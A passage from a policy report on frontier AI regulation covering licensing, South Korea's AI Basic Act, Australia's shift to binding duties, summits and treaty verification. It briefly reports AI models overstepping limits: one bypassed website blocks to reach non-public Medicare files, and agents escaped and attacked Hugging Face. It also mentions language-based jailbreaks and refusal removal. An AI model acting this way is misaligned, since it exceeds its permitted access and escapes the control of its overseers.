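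Approval is the only tool that stops a release by default. The European Commission can have a dangerous model withdrawn, and California may gain the power to order a shutdown, but by then people may have already downloaded the weights. Under a licensing system, a model stays in the laboratory while officials are undecided, which matters if they are overworked or the evidence is unclear. But a release licence does not address agents that escape during development, as some did in summer 2026. A government would need to license development to deal with that, which is much more intrusive.

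Opponents object first to the delay. Beijing officials said in February 2026 that they had cut the city's average filing time to two months (GMT8 Press, *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months*, 2026), which is a long wait in an industry that replaces its best models several times a year. Supporters can reply that China requires hundreds of ordinary chatbots to file, while the Western proposals would cover only a handful of frontier models.

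The wait is worthwhile only if the review is good enough at preventing harm. Suppose that holding back a model for two months costs society $500 million in lost benefits, and that the model would otherwise have a 1% chance of causing $100 billion of harm. The expected harm is $1 billion, so the review would have to prevent the harm at least half the time to justify the delay. The 2024 filing tests could not meet that standard for a cyberattack, because they did not measure a model's ability to carry one out.

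Regulators may lack the expertise to do better. Three years after filing began, Wang Zhiwei, an official at the CAC's data and technology centre, said in CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) that China still needed routine professional testing for contaminated training data and backdoors in open-source components, and of the strength of models' guardrails. A poor review can also do harm if customers and courts treat approval as proof of safety. Microsoft's best reply is that governments have expertise and sensitive data that companies lack, which is especially plausible for weapons. An agency that can withhold approval would also get access to models more easily than one that depends on voluntary agreements.

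Large companies could also use licensing to keep out competitors. The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries often seek regulation for this reason. A high threshold would exempt most start-ups, but a challenger nearing the frontier would still face the licensing requirement just as it became a serious rival.

The most serious objection to requiring approval before release is that it can become a means of political control, as it has in China. The regulator that approves a chatbot there also judges what it may say about the Communist Party, and a company that will need approval for its next product has little reason to argue. A democratic legislature could allow refusals only for a short list of severe harms, require written reasons and let developers appeal to a court. These limits would help, but officials could still pressure a company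 by delaying a decision. Outsiders would also struggle to tell a sound refusal from a political one, because few people besides the developer and the officials would have seen the model.

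## Promotion first, with limited duties: South Korea, Japan, India and Australia

Most governments have no frontier developer to license. Their citizens and companies use models built in the United States or China, sometimes after adapting them, and many of these governments think the larger danger is missing the benefits. They conclude that the law should mainly promote adoption and impose few duties. South Korea, Japan and India have taken this position, as did Australia until an American model broke into one of its government websites in June 2026.

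### The case for adoption first

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) notes that much national AI policy outside the two leading countries aims at a fair share of the benefits, through access to computing power, skills, local languages and domestic industry. It calls this "the more pressing half of the question" for many governments.

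A rural hospital that wants AI to help read scans needs reliable electricity, an internet connection and staff who can tell when the software is wrong. A safety law cannot supply any of these things. According to the Tony Blair Institute's *How Leaders in the Global South Can Devise AI Regulation* (2025), nearly 43% of people in the Global South have no internet access. Governments there also lose skilled people to richer countries. A ministry with a handful of AI specialists has to choose whether they write rules or help hospitals and schools use the technology.

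AI developers usually charge by the token, and *Language Model Tokenizers Introduce Unfairness Between Languages* (Petrov et al., 2023) found that the same text can take up to 15 times as many tokens in one language as in another. Speakers of the worst-served languages therefore pay more, and they often get worse answers because models are trained on little text in their language. Governments can help with this by funding local-language data, but not by requiring developers to publish a safety framework.

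Access to computing power has become a security concern as well as a matter of cost. In June 2026, the US government barred people who were not US citizens from using Mythos and Fable, which showed foreign customers how quickly a country can lose an imported model it depends on. Governments can now cite the ban as a reason to want their own data centres and models.

An importing country also gets less safety from a strict rule than a producing country does. If it delays a new model by a year, its own people lose a year of benefits, but criminals abroad can still use the model against them. The Tony Blair Institute argues that "makers and takers" of technology have fundamentally different interests in regulation, and that the policy debate has largely overlooked this difference.

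The institute has received large donations from Larry Ellison, co-founder of Oracle, which sells computing services to governments, so it has a reason to favour adoption. It still supports some rules, because it thinks businesses need some certainty about the law and that harm from badly tested systems would slow adoption.

### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea has the most detailed law based on this position. The National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024, and it took effect on 22 January 2026. The Act is an industrial policy as well as a regulation. Amendments in force since 21 July direct public bodies to consider AI products first and add support for people who have trouble using AI, according to 이데일리's *AI기본법 시행 반년…‘세계 두 번째’ 타이틀 뒤 남은 과제는* (2026).

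The duties fall on companies that develop AI and on companies that build products or services on somebody else's AI. 이 (2026), in *우리 회사 'AI 지도' 그려야*, gives the example of an online shop that connects a large language model to its customer service chatbot. The shop is covered, but a firm is not covered merely because its staff use AI to summarise internal documents. Companies that offer generative or high-impact AI must tell users in advance that they are dealing with AI. They must also label generative AI output, and label it more clearly if people could mistake an image, video or sound for a real one.

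Beyond these transparency duties, the Act has separate rules for "high-impact" AI, defined by what people use it for, and "high-performance" AI, defined mainly by how powerful it is. A simple program that ranks job applicants could be high-impact, while a frontier model could be high-performance however customers use it.

The lawyer Lee Keun-woo explains the test for high-impact AI in a column carried by 정 (2026), *'고영향 AI'라는 낯선 이름*. A company first checks whether it uses the system in one of ten listed areas: energy, drinking water, healthcare, medical devices, nuclear facilities, biometric analysis for police work, decisions such as hiring and lending, transport, public services, and the assessment of school pupils. The government can add others by decree. The company's own industry does not matter, so a car parts maker that screens job applicants with AI falls under hiring.

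The company then has to judge whether the system's effect is significant, based on how serious, widespread and frequent the harm could be and how far people are actually involved in the decision. Software that corrects typing errors in CVs would not count as significant, but software that scores and ranks the applicants probably would. A manager who approves the ranking unchanged makes little difference to this assessment, even if the manager officially makes the decision.

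The company must complete this review before launching the product, and Lee advises it to keep a record even if it decides the system is not high-impact. If it is unsure, it can ask the Ministry of Science and ICT. A company with a high-impact system must run a risk management plan, prepare an explanation of the training data and the main criteria behind the results, protect users, and publish contact details for the person who supervises the system.

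**High-performance AI.** Article 32 of the Act sets safety duties for the most powerful systems. The company must identify, assess and reduce risks during development and operation, set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and send the results to the science minister. 김 (2026), in *프런티어 AI, 규제 틀 안으로…안전관리 의무화 확산*, explains that a system has to meet all three of these conditions:

- its training took at least 10^26 operations in total;
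- it uses the most advanced AI technology;
- it could have a broad and serious effect on life, physical safety or basic rights.

The compute threshold is almost the same as in the American state laws. A model must pass it and also meet other conditions before Article 32 applies, and the government cannot designate models below the threshold as the European Commission can. The 400-billion-parameter model from the earlier calculation, at 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, would face the EU's strictest duties but fall outside Article 32, even if it proved dangerous.

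The government has promised at least a year without fines or fact-finding investigations. Lee stresses that only the penalties are suspended and that the duties have applied since January. After that period, the maximum fine is 30 million won, or roughly $20,000, which a frontier developer would hardly notice. The Act therefore depends on companies wanting to stay on good terms with the government. 심 (2026), in *AWS "한국 AI 기본법, 글로벌 규제의 참고 사례"*, reports that Amazon's cloud business, AWS, has praised the first year's emphasis on guidance over punishment as an example for other countries. AWS sells AI services, so it would naturally prefer guidance to fines.

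### Confusion over what counts as high-impact

The period without fines was meant to give companies time to learn the rules, but many still do not know whether the rules apply to them. The ministry's support desk had received 461 online queries by late September, 212 of them about the transparency duties, according to *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'…워터마크·고영향AI 혼선 여전* (조, 2026).

At a seminar in Seoul on 16 November, the lawyer Kang Ji-won described a problem with the word "provide". A bank that builds its own AI to screen loan applications provides loans to its customers and uses the AI only internally. It could argue that it does not provide AI, that the Act therefore does not cover it, and that it need not tell applicants that AI assessed them. Applicants who do not know this have little chance of challenging the result. Kang did not think the Act clearly exempts such a bank, but wanted the law to rule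 out that reading, according to 김 (2026), in *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선*.

One lawyer worried that the Act might not cover AI used only inside a company, but business groups complain that it does. *사내용 AI까지 규제?* (박, 2026) reports that the Korea Economic Association, which represents large companies, asked for 19 changes in October and objected that the Act regulates internal AI in the same way as AI sold to customers. The drafting is at fault when both readings are plausible nine months after a law takes effect.

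Kang listed other doubtful cases. The Act names loan screening, but it is unclear whether insurance pricing or automated share trading also counts. It also names hiring, but other personnel decisions are harder to classify. If an employee considers an AI score along with other factors, someone has to work out how much the score influenced the decision. Some companies are considering their own "medium-risk" category for services that might harm consumers but are not high-impact.

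The ministry is revising its guideline on high-impact AI. It hopes to finish in January 2027 and has promised to publish by the end of June, according to 서울신문's *“AI 늦출 여유 없다”…정부, 고영향 AI 기준 내년 상반기 구체화* (2026). The promised minimum of one year without fines ends on 22 January, so the government should extend it if the revision is late.

Members of the National Assembly introduced nine bills to amend the Act between 22 June and 3 August 2026. 안 (2026), in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*, finds that the bills would tighten some rules and loosen others. One would let the government designate and manage models that threaten national security, which would partly close the gap below 10^26. Another would require companies to define in advance what an AI agent is allowed to do. A third would remove the labelling duty where AI has only corrected colours or filled in a background.

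Jeong Jun-hwa, a researcher at the National Assembly's research service, told the November seminar that legislators should assess the social and economic effects of new rules before adding them. Jeong also pointed out that the Act does too little to address compensation. If an agent makes a series of decisions within seconds and causes damage, the victim may not know which step went wrong, or whether to blame the developer or the company that operated the agent. Keeping records that let investigators reconstruct an accident would help victims, perhaps more than a longer list of high-impact uses would.

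### Japan and India rely on cooperation

Japan's AI Promotion Act, which parliament passed in May 2025, asks much less of companies. It created a strategy headquarters led by the prime minister and tells businesses to cooperate with government policy. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) describes the Act as working through guidance, requests for information and public disclosure, without penalties for private companies. If an AI system violates people's rights, the Act lets officials investigate and advise the company.

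This approach can work where companies value their reputation with officials and customers, as large Japanese firms generally do, but it is less suitable for foreign developers with few staff or customers in the country. It also avoids the trouble South Korea has had with definitions, because a company that faces no penalty has less need to know which category its product falls into.

India briefly tried a stricter approach. In March 2024, its technology ministry issued an advisory telling companies to seek government approval before launching some new AI tools, but it withdrew the requirement within weeks after industry protested. The ministry's *India AI Governance Guidelines*, published in November 2025, recommend relying on existing laws for the time being and include "Innovation over Restraint" among their seven principles.

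The Indian guidelines treat access to AI resources as part of governance. They describe a public programme that offers start-ups and researchers shared datasets and subsidised use of more than 38,000 graphics processors, the chips that train AI models. Another government programme, Bhashini, builds translation and speech tools for Indian languages. On safety, the guidelines propose a national database of AI incidents and voluntary commitments by companies. Some narrower duties are binding. Since February 2026, India's internet rules have required platforms to label realistic AI-generated images, audio and video.

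A database that depends on voluntary reports will probably miss the incidents that embarrass companies most, so India may learn less from it than intended.

### Brazil, Kenya, Nigeria, Vietnam and the United Kingdom

Brazil is moving towards a broader law. Its Senate approved a bill in December 2024 that sorts AI systems by risk, much as the EU does, and sent it to the Chamber of Deputies. Schwab and colleagues described the country as still legislating in July 2026.

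Kenya published a national AI strategy for 2025 to 2030 and has meanwhile relied on older laws. In September 2024 its courts let former Facebook moderators go ahead with a $1.6 billion claim under labour law. By July 2026 Kenya was drafting some of the most demanding duties for AI providers among the countries Schwab and colleagues studied.

Nigeria was doing the same. It has also shown that a country that imports technology can use ordinary law against a technology giant. In July 2024, the country's consumer protection agency fined Meta $220 million over the company's use of Nigerians' data.

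Vietnam's National Assembly passed a general AI law in December 2025, which took effect on 1 March 2026. Providers classify their own systems as high, medium or low risk, and high-risk systems need a conformity assessment. Companies that were already running a system have until March 2027 to comply, or September 2027 in health, education and finance. The law also sets up a fund for AI development.

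In July 2024, the United Kingdom's new Labour government promised a frontier model law with requirements for developers of the most powerful models. The law did not follow in the next two years. In August 2026 the country still relied on its existing sectoral regulators, according to Prabhakar and colleagues, while its AI Security Institute tested models that developers chose to share.

### Australia changes course twice

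Australia first planned binding rules on uses of AI. In September 2024 Ed Husic, then industry minister, proposed ten mandatory "guardrails" for AI in high-risk settings, including testing, human oversight and record-keeping. The government dropped them when it published its National AI Plan on 2 December 2025. The law firm MinterEllison confirmed in *Australia introduces a national AI plan* that there would be no standalone AI Act. Johnson (2025) wrote in *Mandatory AI guardrails put 'on hold' with the release of national plan* that the government had given business what it wanted. The academics Goldenfein, Parker and Weatherall (2025) called the decision "a major reversal" in *Australia's national AI plan has just been released*.

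The Australian government argued that most of the necessary law already existed. *Keep Australians safe*, a chapter of the plan, cites a Treasury review which found that consumers have the same protection when they buy AI products as when they buy anything else. A new AI Safety Institute would watch for gaps in the law, and the government promised to "not hesitate to intervene" if more regulation was needed.

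In July 2026 ministers announced a set of Australian Standards for AI, but they mainly covered data centres. Albanese, Ayres and Charlton said in *AI in Australia's interests* that large centres would have to underwrite their own new power supply, pay their full connection costs and use water efficiently. The ministers expected to put the standards into law in early 2027.

The incident that changed the policy had already happened by then, but the government did not know about it. On 18 June, an OpenAI model researching public spending on medicines bypassed the blocks on a website with statistics from Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and reached files that were not public. EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026) reports that the model obtained no personal details, only aggregate figures that have since been published.

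The harm was slight, but OpenAI took a long time to report it. The company told the government in September, in a message to a generic inbox that staff checked once a day, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026).

An Australian parliamentary committee recommended in October that independent experts work inside leading AI companies and report what they find. It also recommended that companies be allowed to train new models in Australia only if they give security agencies early access to them. Jason Kwon of OpenAI, who had opposed California's S.B. 1047 two years earlier, apologised to the committee and said the company would support compulsory incident reporting, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026).

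On 10 November Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced a plan for binding duties on frontier developers that want to operate in Australia. They would have to:

- secure their models throughout development and deployment;
- assess and manage serious risks;
- allow independent evaluation;
- report incidents quickly;
- publish safety frameworks;
- follow standards that the government updates as the technology changes.

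A new regulator would enforce these duties and could impose "significant" penalties, White reports in *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations*. The government has not said how large the penalties would be, which models the duties would cover, or when it will introduce the bill. It accepted all 18 recommendations of a review of the Medicare breach, according to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026). One recommendation was to consider criminal penalties for the worst violations.

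Most of these duties already exist in the EU's Code or in American state laws, although Albanese called Australia "a first mover". His government had chosen to wait for evidence, but it acted unusually quickly when the evidence came from its own website.

Australia still promotes AI. The parliamentary committee's final report, published in late November, makes more than 40 recommendations, according to Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI*. They include more investment in data centres and computing capacity reserved for domestic use, and conditions on companies that train advanced models in the country, according to Telecompaper's *Australian AI committee backs data centre investment and local compute*.

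### Risks from models they cannot inspect

Critics of the adoption-first position object that importing countries bear the risks of models they cannot examine. These countries have to govern products from foreign companies that they "cannot license or tax", as Schwab and colleagues put it. A government without access to the developer's test results has to trust the company or a foreign regulator, and perhaps neither has tested the model for local conditions. In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (2023), Yong and colleagues translated harmful requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic and got past the model's safeguards 79% of the time. GPT-4 is long out of date, but safety tests in English still cannot show how a newer model behaves in Zulu.

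The policy analyst Anton Leicht gives the usual reply, that deployment is what these countries can govern. A government can decide whether a hospital may use a model for diagnosis, what a bank must tell loan applicants and which systems its own agencies buy, all without cooperation from a laboratory in San Francisco. South Korea's high-impact rules work this way, and most of the harm they address, such as being unfairly rejected for a job, does depend on how somebody uses the system.

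Deployment rules would not have prevented the Medicare breach, because OpenAI was still training the model and nobody in Australia had deployed it. Better protection for the website might have stopped the breach, so the committee asked the government to review the security of its data. But only a duty on the developer could have made OpenAI report the breach in June.

Australia attaches such duties to access to its market, so the value of that market limits what it can demand. For example, a developer that made $300 million a year in profit from a country would pay $5 million a year for a team to report incidents and deal with the regulator, but it would leave rather than pay $400 million a year to maintain a separate, safer version of its model for that country. A middle power acting alone can therefore probably get reports, documents and some access for testers, but it would need other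 countries to make the same demand before it could change how a developer builds its models. A company that releases its model's weights for anyone to download, and has no business in Australia to lose, could ignore the duties altogether.

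## International bodies and the case for binding global rules

A country that cannot change a foreign developer's behaviour alone can join with others, and governments have set up many forums for this since 2023. None of these forums can order a company to test, delay or withdraw a model, and almost all international arrangements on AI so far are voluntary. International law works mostly through states, which negotiate and ratify treaties and then pass laws that companies must obey. A state that does not ratify a treaty is usually not bound by it. Advocates of binding global rules want a treaty for frontier AI, or an institution with similar force.

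### What each body can do

| Body or agreement | Who belongs | What it does | What it can compel |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI summits | Governments, companies and experts whom the host invites | Issue declarations and collect promises | Nothing |
| Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments | 20 companies, four of which joined after the summit | Commit signatories to publish safety frameworks with risk thresholds | Nothing |
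| International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science | AI safety institutes or similar offices; the ten founders include the US, the UK, the EU, Japan and Kenya | Runs joint tests and compares methods | Nothing |
| International AI Safety Report | Independent experts, with advisers from about 30 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN | Assesses the evidence on risks | Nothing |
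| G7 Hiroshima Process and OECD reporting | The G7 and the EU; companies from any country can report | Publishes a code of conduct and companies' answers to a questionnaire | Nothing |
| Council of Europe convention on AI | Open to states beyond Europe; signatories include the EU, the UK, the US, Canada and Japan | Protects human rights, democracy and the rule of law | Duties on states that ratify it, once in force |
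| UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI | 40 experts serving in a personal capacity | Writes a yearly report | Nothing |
| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | All UN member states | Holds a yearly meeting | Nothing |
| ISO, IEC and other standards bodies | Mostly national standards organisations | Write technical standards | Nothing directly, but laws and contracts can require a standard |

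The Seoul commitments come closest to limiting what a company may build. Each signatory promised to define thresholds at which a model's severe risks would become intolerable, and not to develop or deploy any model whose risks it could not keep below them. But each company chooses its own thresholds and judges for itself whether a model has crossed them. Nobody can penalise a company that abandons its commitments, and compliance has been uneven.

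The work of the network of safety institutes is more technical. In their first joint exercise, in 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the same tests on one of Meta's Llama models. They did this because the result of an AI test depends on details such as how a question is worded and how many attempts the model gets. If two institutes get different scores for the same model, neither government can rely on the other's work, and each has to repeat it. The members dropped "safety" from the network's name in December 2025. The network has no right of access to any model, although the European Commission, one of its members, has had one under the AI Act since August 2026.

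Two groups of scientists assess the evidence on AI. One writes the International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned at the Bletchley summit and which describes risks without recommending policies. The other is a UN panel with a wider brief that includes the benefits of AI. No country may have more than two of the panel's 40 seats. The General Assembly appointed its members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. Secretary-General António Guterres says the panel gives all countries the same evidence, while the Global Dialogue gives each of them a voice (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). The arrangement resembles the one for climate change, where a scientific panel reports and governments negotiate separately. Climate negotiators eventually produced treaties, but the Global Dialogue has no mandate to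 write one.

Under the Hiroshima Process, the G7 countries agreed a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI in October 2023. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries that does economic research, began publishing companies' accounts of how they follow the code in 2025. About 20 organisations took part in the first round. The format makes companies easier to compare, but they write their own answers, which nobody audits.

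The only treaty in the table comes from the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU. Its AI convention opened for signature in September 2024 and takes effect after five signatories, including at least three Council members, have ratified it. That had not happened by early 2026. States that ratify must make sure that public bodies respect human rights when they use AI. For private companies, they can either apply the convention's duties or take other suitable measures. They do not have to apply the convention to national security. It also generally leaves out research on systems that are not yet available to users, so it would do little about an agent that escapes during training.

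Standards bodies can influence regulation despite lacking formal power. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, sets out how an organisation should manage AI, for example by assigning responsibilities and assessing risks. An auditor can certify that a company follows it, though certification is little evidence of whether a particular model is dangerous. World Trade Organization rules generally require members to base technical regulations on international standards where suitable ones exist. A good standard for testing frontier models could therefore affect laws in most of the world without a new treaty. However, an international standard typically takes about three years to write.

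The UN Security Council could in principle bind every country, because it can make decisions that all member states must carry out. In 2004 it used this power to require them to pass laws that keep weapons of mass destruction away from terrorists. The United States, China, Russia, France and Britain can each veto such a decision. The Council has mostly held debates on AI safety. Yoshua Bengio addressed the Council in September 2026, while the United States was rejecting any push to regulate the technology, according to The Canadian Press' *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (2026).

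### The summits from Bletchley to New Delhi

Britain designed the Bletchley Park summit of November 2023 around the dangers of frontier models. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration with the EU that warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm". At the Seoul summit the following May, the hosts gave innovation and inclusion equal standing with safety, but companies made the most specific safety promises of any summit.

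By February 2025 France had renamed the event the AI Action Summit and devoted much of the programme to investment, jobs and public-interest uses of AI. US Vice President JD Vance told delegates that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future of AI. China signed the final statement, but the United States and Britain declined, for nearly opposite reasons. Vance warned against excessive regulation, while the British government thought the statement too vague on global governance and too weak on national security.

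India hosted the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026. It was the first summit in the series to be held in a developing country, and discussion centred on adoption, such as how farmers, hospitals and schools could use AI. Developers made new voluntary promises to share anonymised information about how people use their models and to improve testing in more languages. These promises are useful, but neither requires a company to hold back a model, which was the hardest part of the Seoul commitments. More than 80 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed the final declaration. The United States did so even though the head of its delegation, Michael Kratsios, told the summit that "we totally reject global governance of AI", which suggests that the declaration required little. Switzerland is due to host the next summit in Geneva in 2027.

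Part of this shift came from the change of government in Washington, and part came from the presence of countries without a frontier developer, whose priorities differed from those of the rich countries that dominated the first summit.

The incidents of 2026 put safety back on the international agenda, this time at the initiative of smaller countries. In November, Barbados hosted a Special Summit on AI Safety in Bridgetown, outside the main summit series. Participants urged support for an international effort to keep frontier models under human control, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). They also proposed regional pools of graphics processors to give every country a basic level of computing power, so the summit addressed safety and access together.

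### Why advocates want binding rules

Harm from a frontier model does not stay in the country that regulates its developer. Australians had no say in how OpenAI trained the model that got into their Medicare website. After escaped OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, EU technology commissioner Henna Virkkunen warned that such incidents are often international and likely to recur, according to Uuk's summary of a Financial Times report. Even if fifty countries adopted the same testing rule, they could not stop a developer elsewhere from publishing a dangerous model's weights.

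Competition between countries is another argument for binding rules. Suppose two countries would both be safer if their developers spent three more months testing each new model. If only one country's developers wait, they may lose customers to the other's, and their government may fear falling behind militarily. Each country therefore hurries, although both would prefer the slower pace. A voluntary promise doesn't help much, because each side has a reason to break it and knows that the other does too. A binding rule with inspections could create more serious consequences for breaking it and let each side see that the other is complying.

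The case for binding global rules depends on governments agreeing that the danger from AI is serious. A government that thinks extra testing is mostly a waste of time has no reason to want a treaty under which every country does it.

### The September call and Canada's board

The leaders who signed the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models in September 2026 made three requests, set out in the text on the website of the President of the Republic of Finland:

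- Companies should adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before deployment and enough access for qualified independent evaluators.
- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that every region has scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
- UN member states should "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when a model crosses a capability threshold.

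The last of these powers would be new. If governments had agreed beforehand that finding thousands of unknown software flaws was such a threshold, Anthropic's announcement of Mythos would have triggered a meeting where countries could have discussed how to repair their software before other developers caught up. Such meetings would require a common definition of the threshold, which does not exist, and quick access to test results, which only the EU can demand by law from most developers. The statement uses the cautious word "explore" and does not bind its signatories to any of this.

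Stanciuc pointed out that the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India were missing from the list. Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* cautioned that declining to sign is different from rejecting the principle, and events soon supported this for some of the six. Four days after the statement came out, President Emmanuel Macron of France called for an international organisation on AI, according to AFP's *IA* (2026). Britain and Japan joined a similar French declaration in November.

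Canada has proposed a more specific institution, a Technology Stability Board. Its AI minister, Evan Solomon, was discussing a safety organisation with other G7 countries in September (The Canadian Press, *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*, 2026). On 3 December he told reporters that governments needed to set something up very quickly (Karadeglija, *AI minister says need for global tech stability board is urgent*, 2026). The civil society groups that wrote to EU leaders in November asked them to back the idea.

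The name recalls the Financial Stability Board, which Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, chaired from 2011 to 2018. The G20 created that board in 2009, after the financial crisis, to watch for dangers in the banking system and coordinate rules. It has no legal power over its members. They agree on standards, write them into their own laws and review one another's progress, so a country that falls behind faces embarrassment and may worry investors. An AI board like this would be much easier to create than a treaty organisation. But bank regulators already had strong powers at home when they began to coordinate. Most governments have no comparable power over frontier developers, so their officials would have little to coordinate until those governments passed laws.

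### The Paris Call and the one-year deadline

On 9 November 2026, Macron gathered about 50 leaders, executives and researchers, many by video, for a meeting that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral AI. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published a day later, adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone but leaves out Sakana AI, a Japanese company.

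Developers that signed promised to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks. They also promised mechanisms to shut down models under their control, including during training and internal use. OpenAI made this promise, though it opposed California's S.B. 1047, which would have made a shutdown capability compulsory. The companies also recognised the danger of "abliteration", a technique for removing a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests, which anyone with the weights can attempt.

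The governments promised to give whistleblowers secure channels. All the signatories agreed to build a common framework for evaluating models, publish non-sensitive test results in a standard format and share warnings about serious incidents. If they do, a small country's safety office could look up how a model performed in British or French tests without repeating them.

The declaration's weakest passage concerns outside testing. Developers agree to support it "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with "existing practices and arrangements", so a company can keep the promise by doing what it already does. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* that CeSIA, a French safety organisation, complained that the declaration lacks teeth. The declaration sets no common limit on risk. Google, Meta and the governments of the United States and China did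 not sign, although US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussion. The signatories may not have settled how far to go in checking compliance, since the Canadian version lists their urgent priorities as transparency, incident reporting and risk management, while the Dutch version adds verification.

Two weeks later, in Bridgetown, Guterres asked UN members to develop within a year a framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight. He suggested starting with agreed safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight, according to AFP's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). He also wanted countries to be more open about near misses, most of which need not be reported under California's S.B. 53. The next day he told the Security Council that AI companies should be as accountable as the makers of aircraft and medicines.

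A year is very short for a multilateral agreement, and Guterres's term ends on 31 December 2026, so his successor will have to pursue it. Britain may be better placed to make progress, because it takes over the G20 presidency in 2027 and Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants to use the position to broker a global agreement. Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l’IA* (2026) reported after the Paris meeting that the British government still intended to bring international AI norms to the G20. The G20 includes the United States, China and India, none of which signed in September or November, but it works by consensus, so any one of them can block anything stronger than a weak text.

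### Talks between the United States and China

American and Chinese companies build almost all frontier models, so their two governments could achieve more together than the other signatories combined. The two governments have discussed AI since 2023, with modest results. Their officials met in Geneva in May 2024 but issued no joint statement. That November, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The promise was narrow and easy to make, because neither government wanted to let AI make that decision.

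The talks resumed in autumn 2026. After a summit in September, Washington announced a bilateral AI dialogue and a channel for AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The channel could be valuable even without a treaty. If an escaped American AI agent attacked a Chinese power company, officials in Beijing would need to know within hours whether it was an accident or an attack by the US government. A call from Washington would not prove that it was an accident, but officials would be much more suspicious without one.

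Donald Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke wrote in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) that Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" without explaining them, while China's account said AI should stay under human control. Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America noted in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) that no written statement released after the talks contained that agreement. None of these exchanges places a duty on developers.

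In July 2025 China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, likely to be based in Shanghai, and stressed help for developing countries. Western governments may hesitate to give authority over AI safety to a body that China hosts, and China would probably distrust one that began in the G7. The UN is less likely to face such distrust, but the American vote against its scientific panel suggests that the United States would resist giving it much power.

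### Rules without the leading powers

The obvious objection to a binding agreement is that the countries that matter most will refuse to join. For the US to join a treaty, the president must support it and two-thirds of the Senate must consent, a higher threshold than any of the bills before Congress faces. A president can make some agreements without the Senate, but the next president can often drop them, much as Trump revoked Biden's executive order. The EU hopes that the midterm results have weakened Trump's resistance. Uuk's summary quotes no American official who agrees, and Commission President Ursula von der Leyen expects progress to take time.

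Supporters of a treaty can answer that a smaller group of countries could start one and put those that stay outside at a disadvantage. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, did this partly by restricting members' trade in those chemicals with countries that had not joined, so producers outside the treaty lost customers. Members of an AI agreement could similarly refuse market access to models that had not passed a common test. The Netherlands, which signed both the September call and the Paris Call, is home to ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips.

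This leverage is real but hard to use. A country that refused an American model would deprive its own hospitals and businesses of it, and withholding chip equipment from the United States would invite retaliation from an ally that most signatories depend on for defence. A group without the two leading powers could probably secure common testing and incident reports, but it is much less likely to stop an American or Chinese company from training a model that the company's government wants.

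### Checking that everyone complies

Even willing governments would need to know that the others were keeping their word. Inspectors can count warheads and weigh uranium, but a model is a computer file that somebody can copy in minutes. Most proposals therefore try to monitor the chips that train it. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit described how this could work for a rule on large training runs:

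1. Each chip in a data centre occasionally stores a fingerprint of the model weights it is working on.
2. The developer keeps a record of every training run and gives inspectors enough of it to check.
3. Inspectors pick chips at random and see whether the stored fingerprints match the declared runs.
4. Governments track advanced chips from the factory, so that nobody can assemble a large undeclared stock.

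Random sampling is surprisingly effective. If a fraction f of the chips carries evidence of a forbidden run and inspectors examine n of them, the chance of finding at least one is

P = 1 − (1 − f)^n

If 1% of the chips are involved in a violation, a random sample of 300 has about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99^300) of including at least one of them. That chance is almost the same for a data centre with 100,000 chips as for one with a million, so inspections need not be very intrusive.

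But a government that intends to cheat will use chips that inspectors do not know about, and sampling declared chips reveals nothing about those. How good the detection has to be depends on what is at stake. If cheating brings a gain G when it succeeds and a loss L when others discover it, a self-interested government complies only if the probability of discovery is greater than

G / (G + L)

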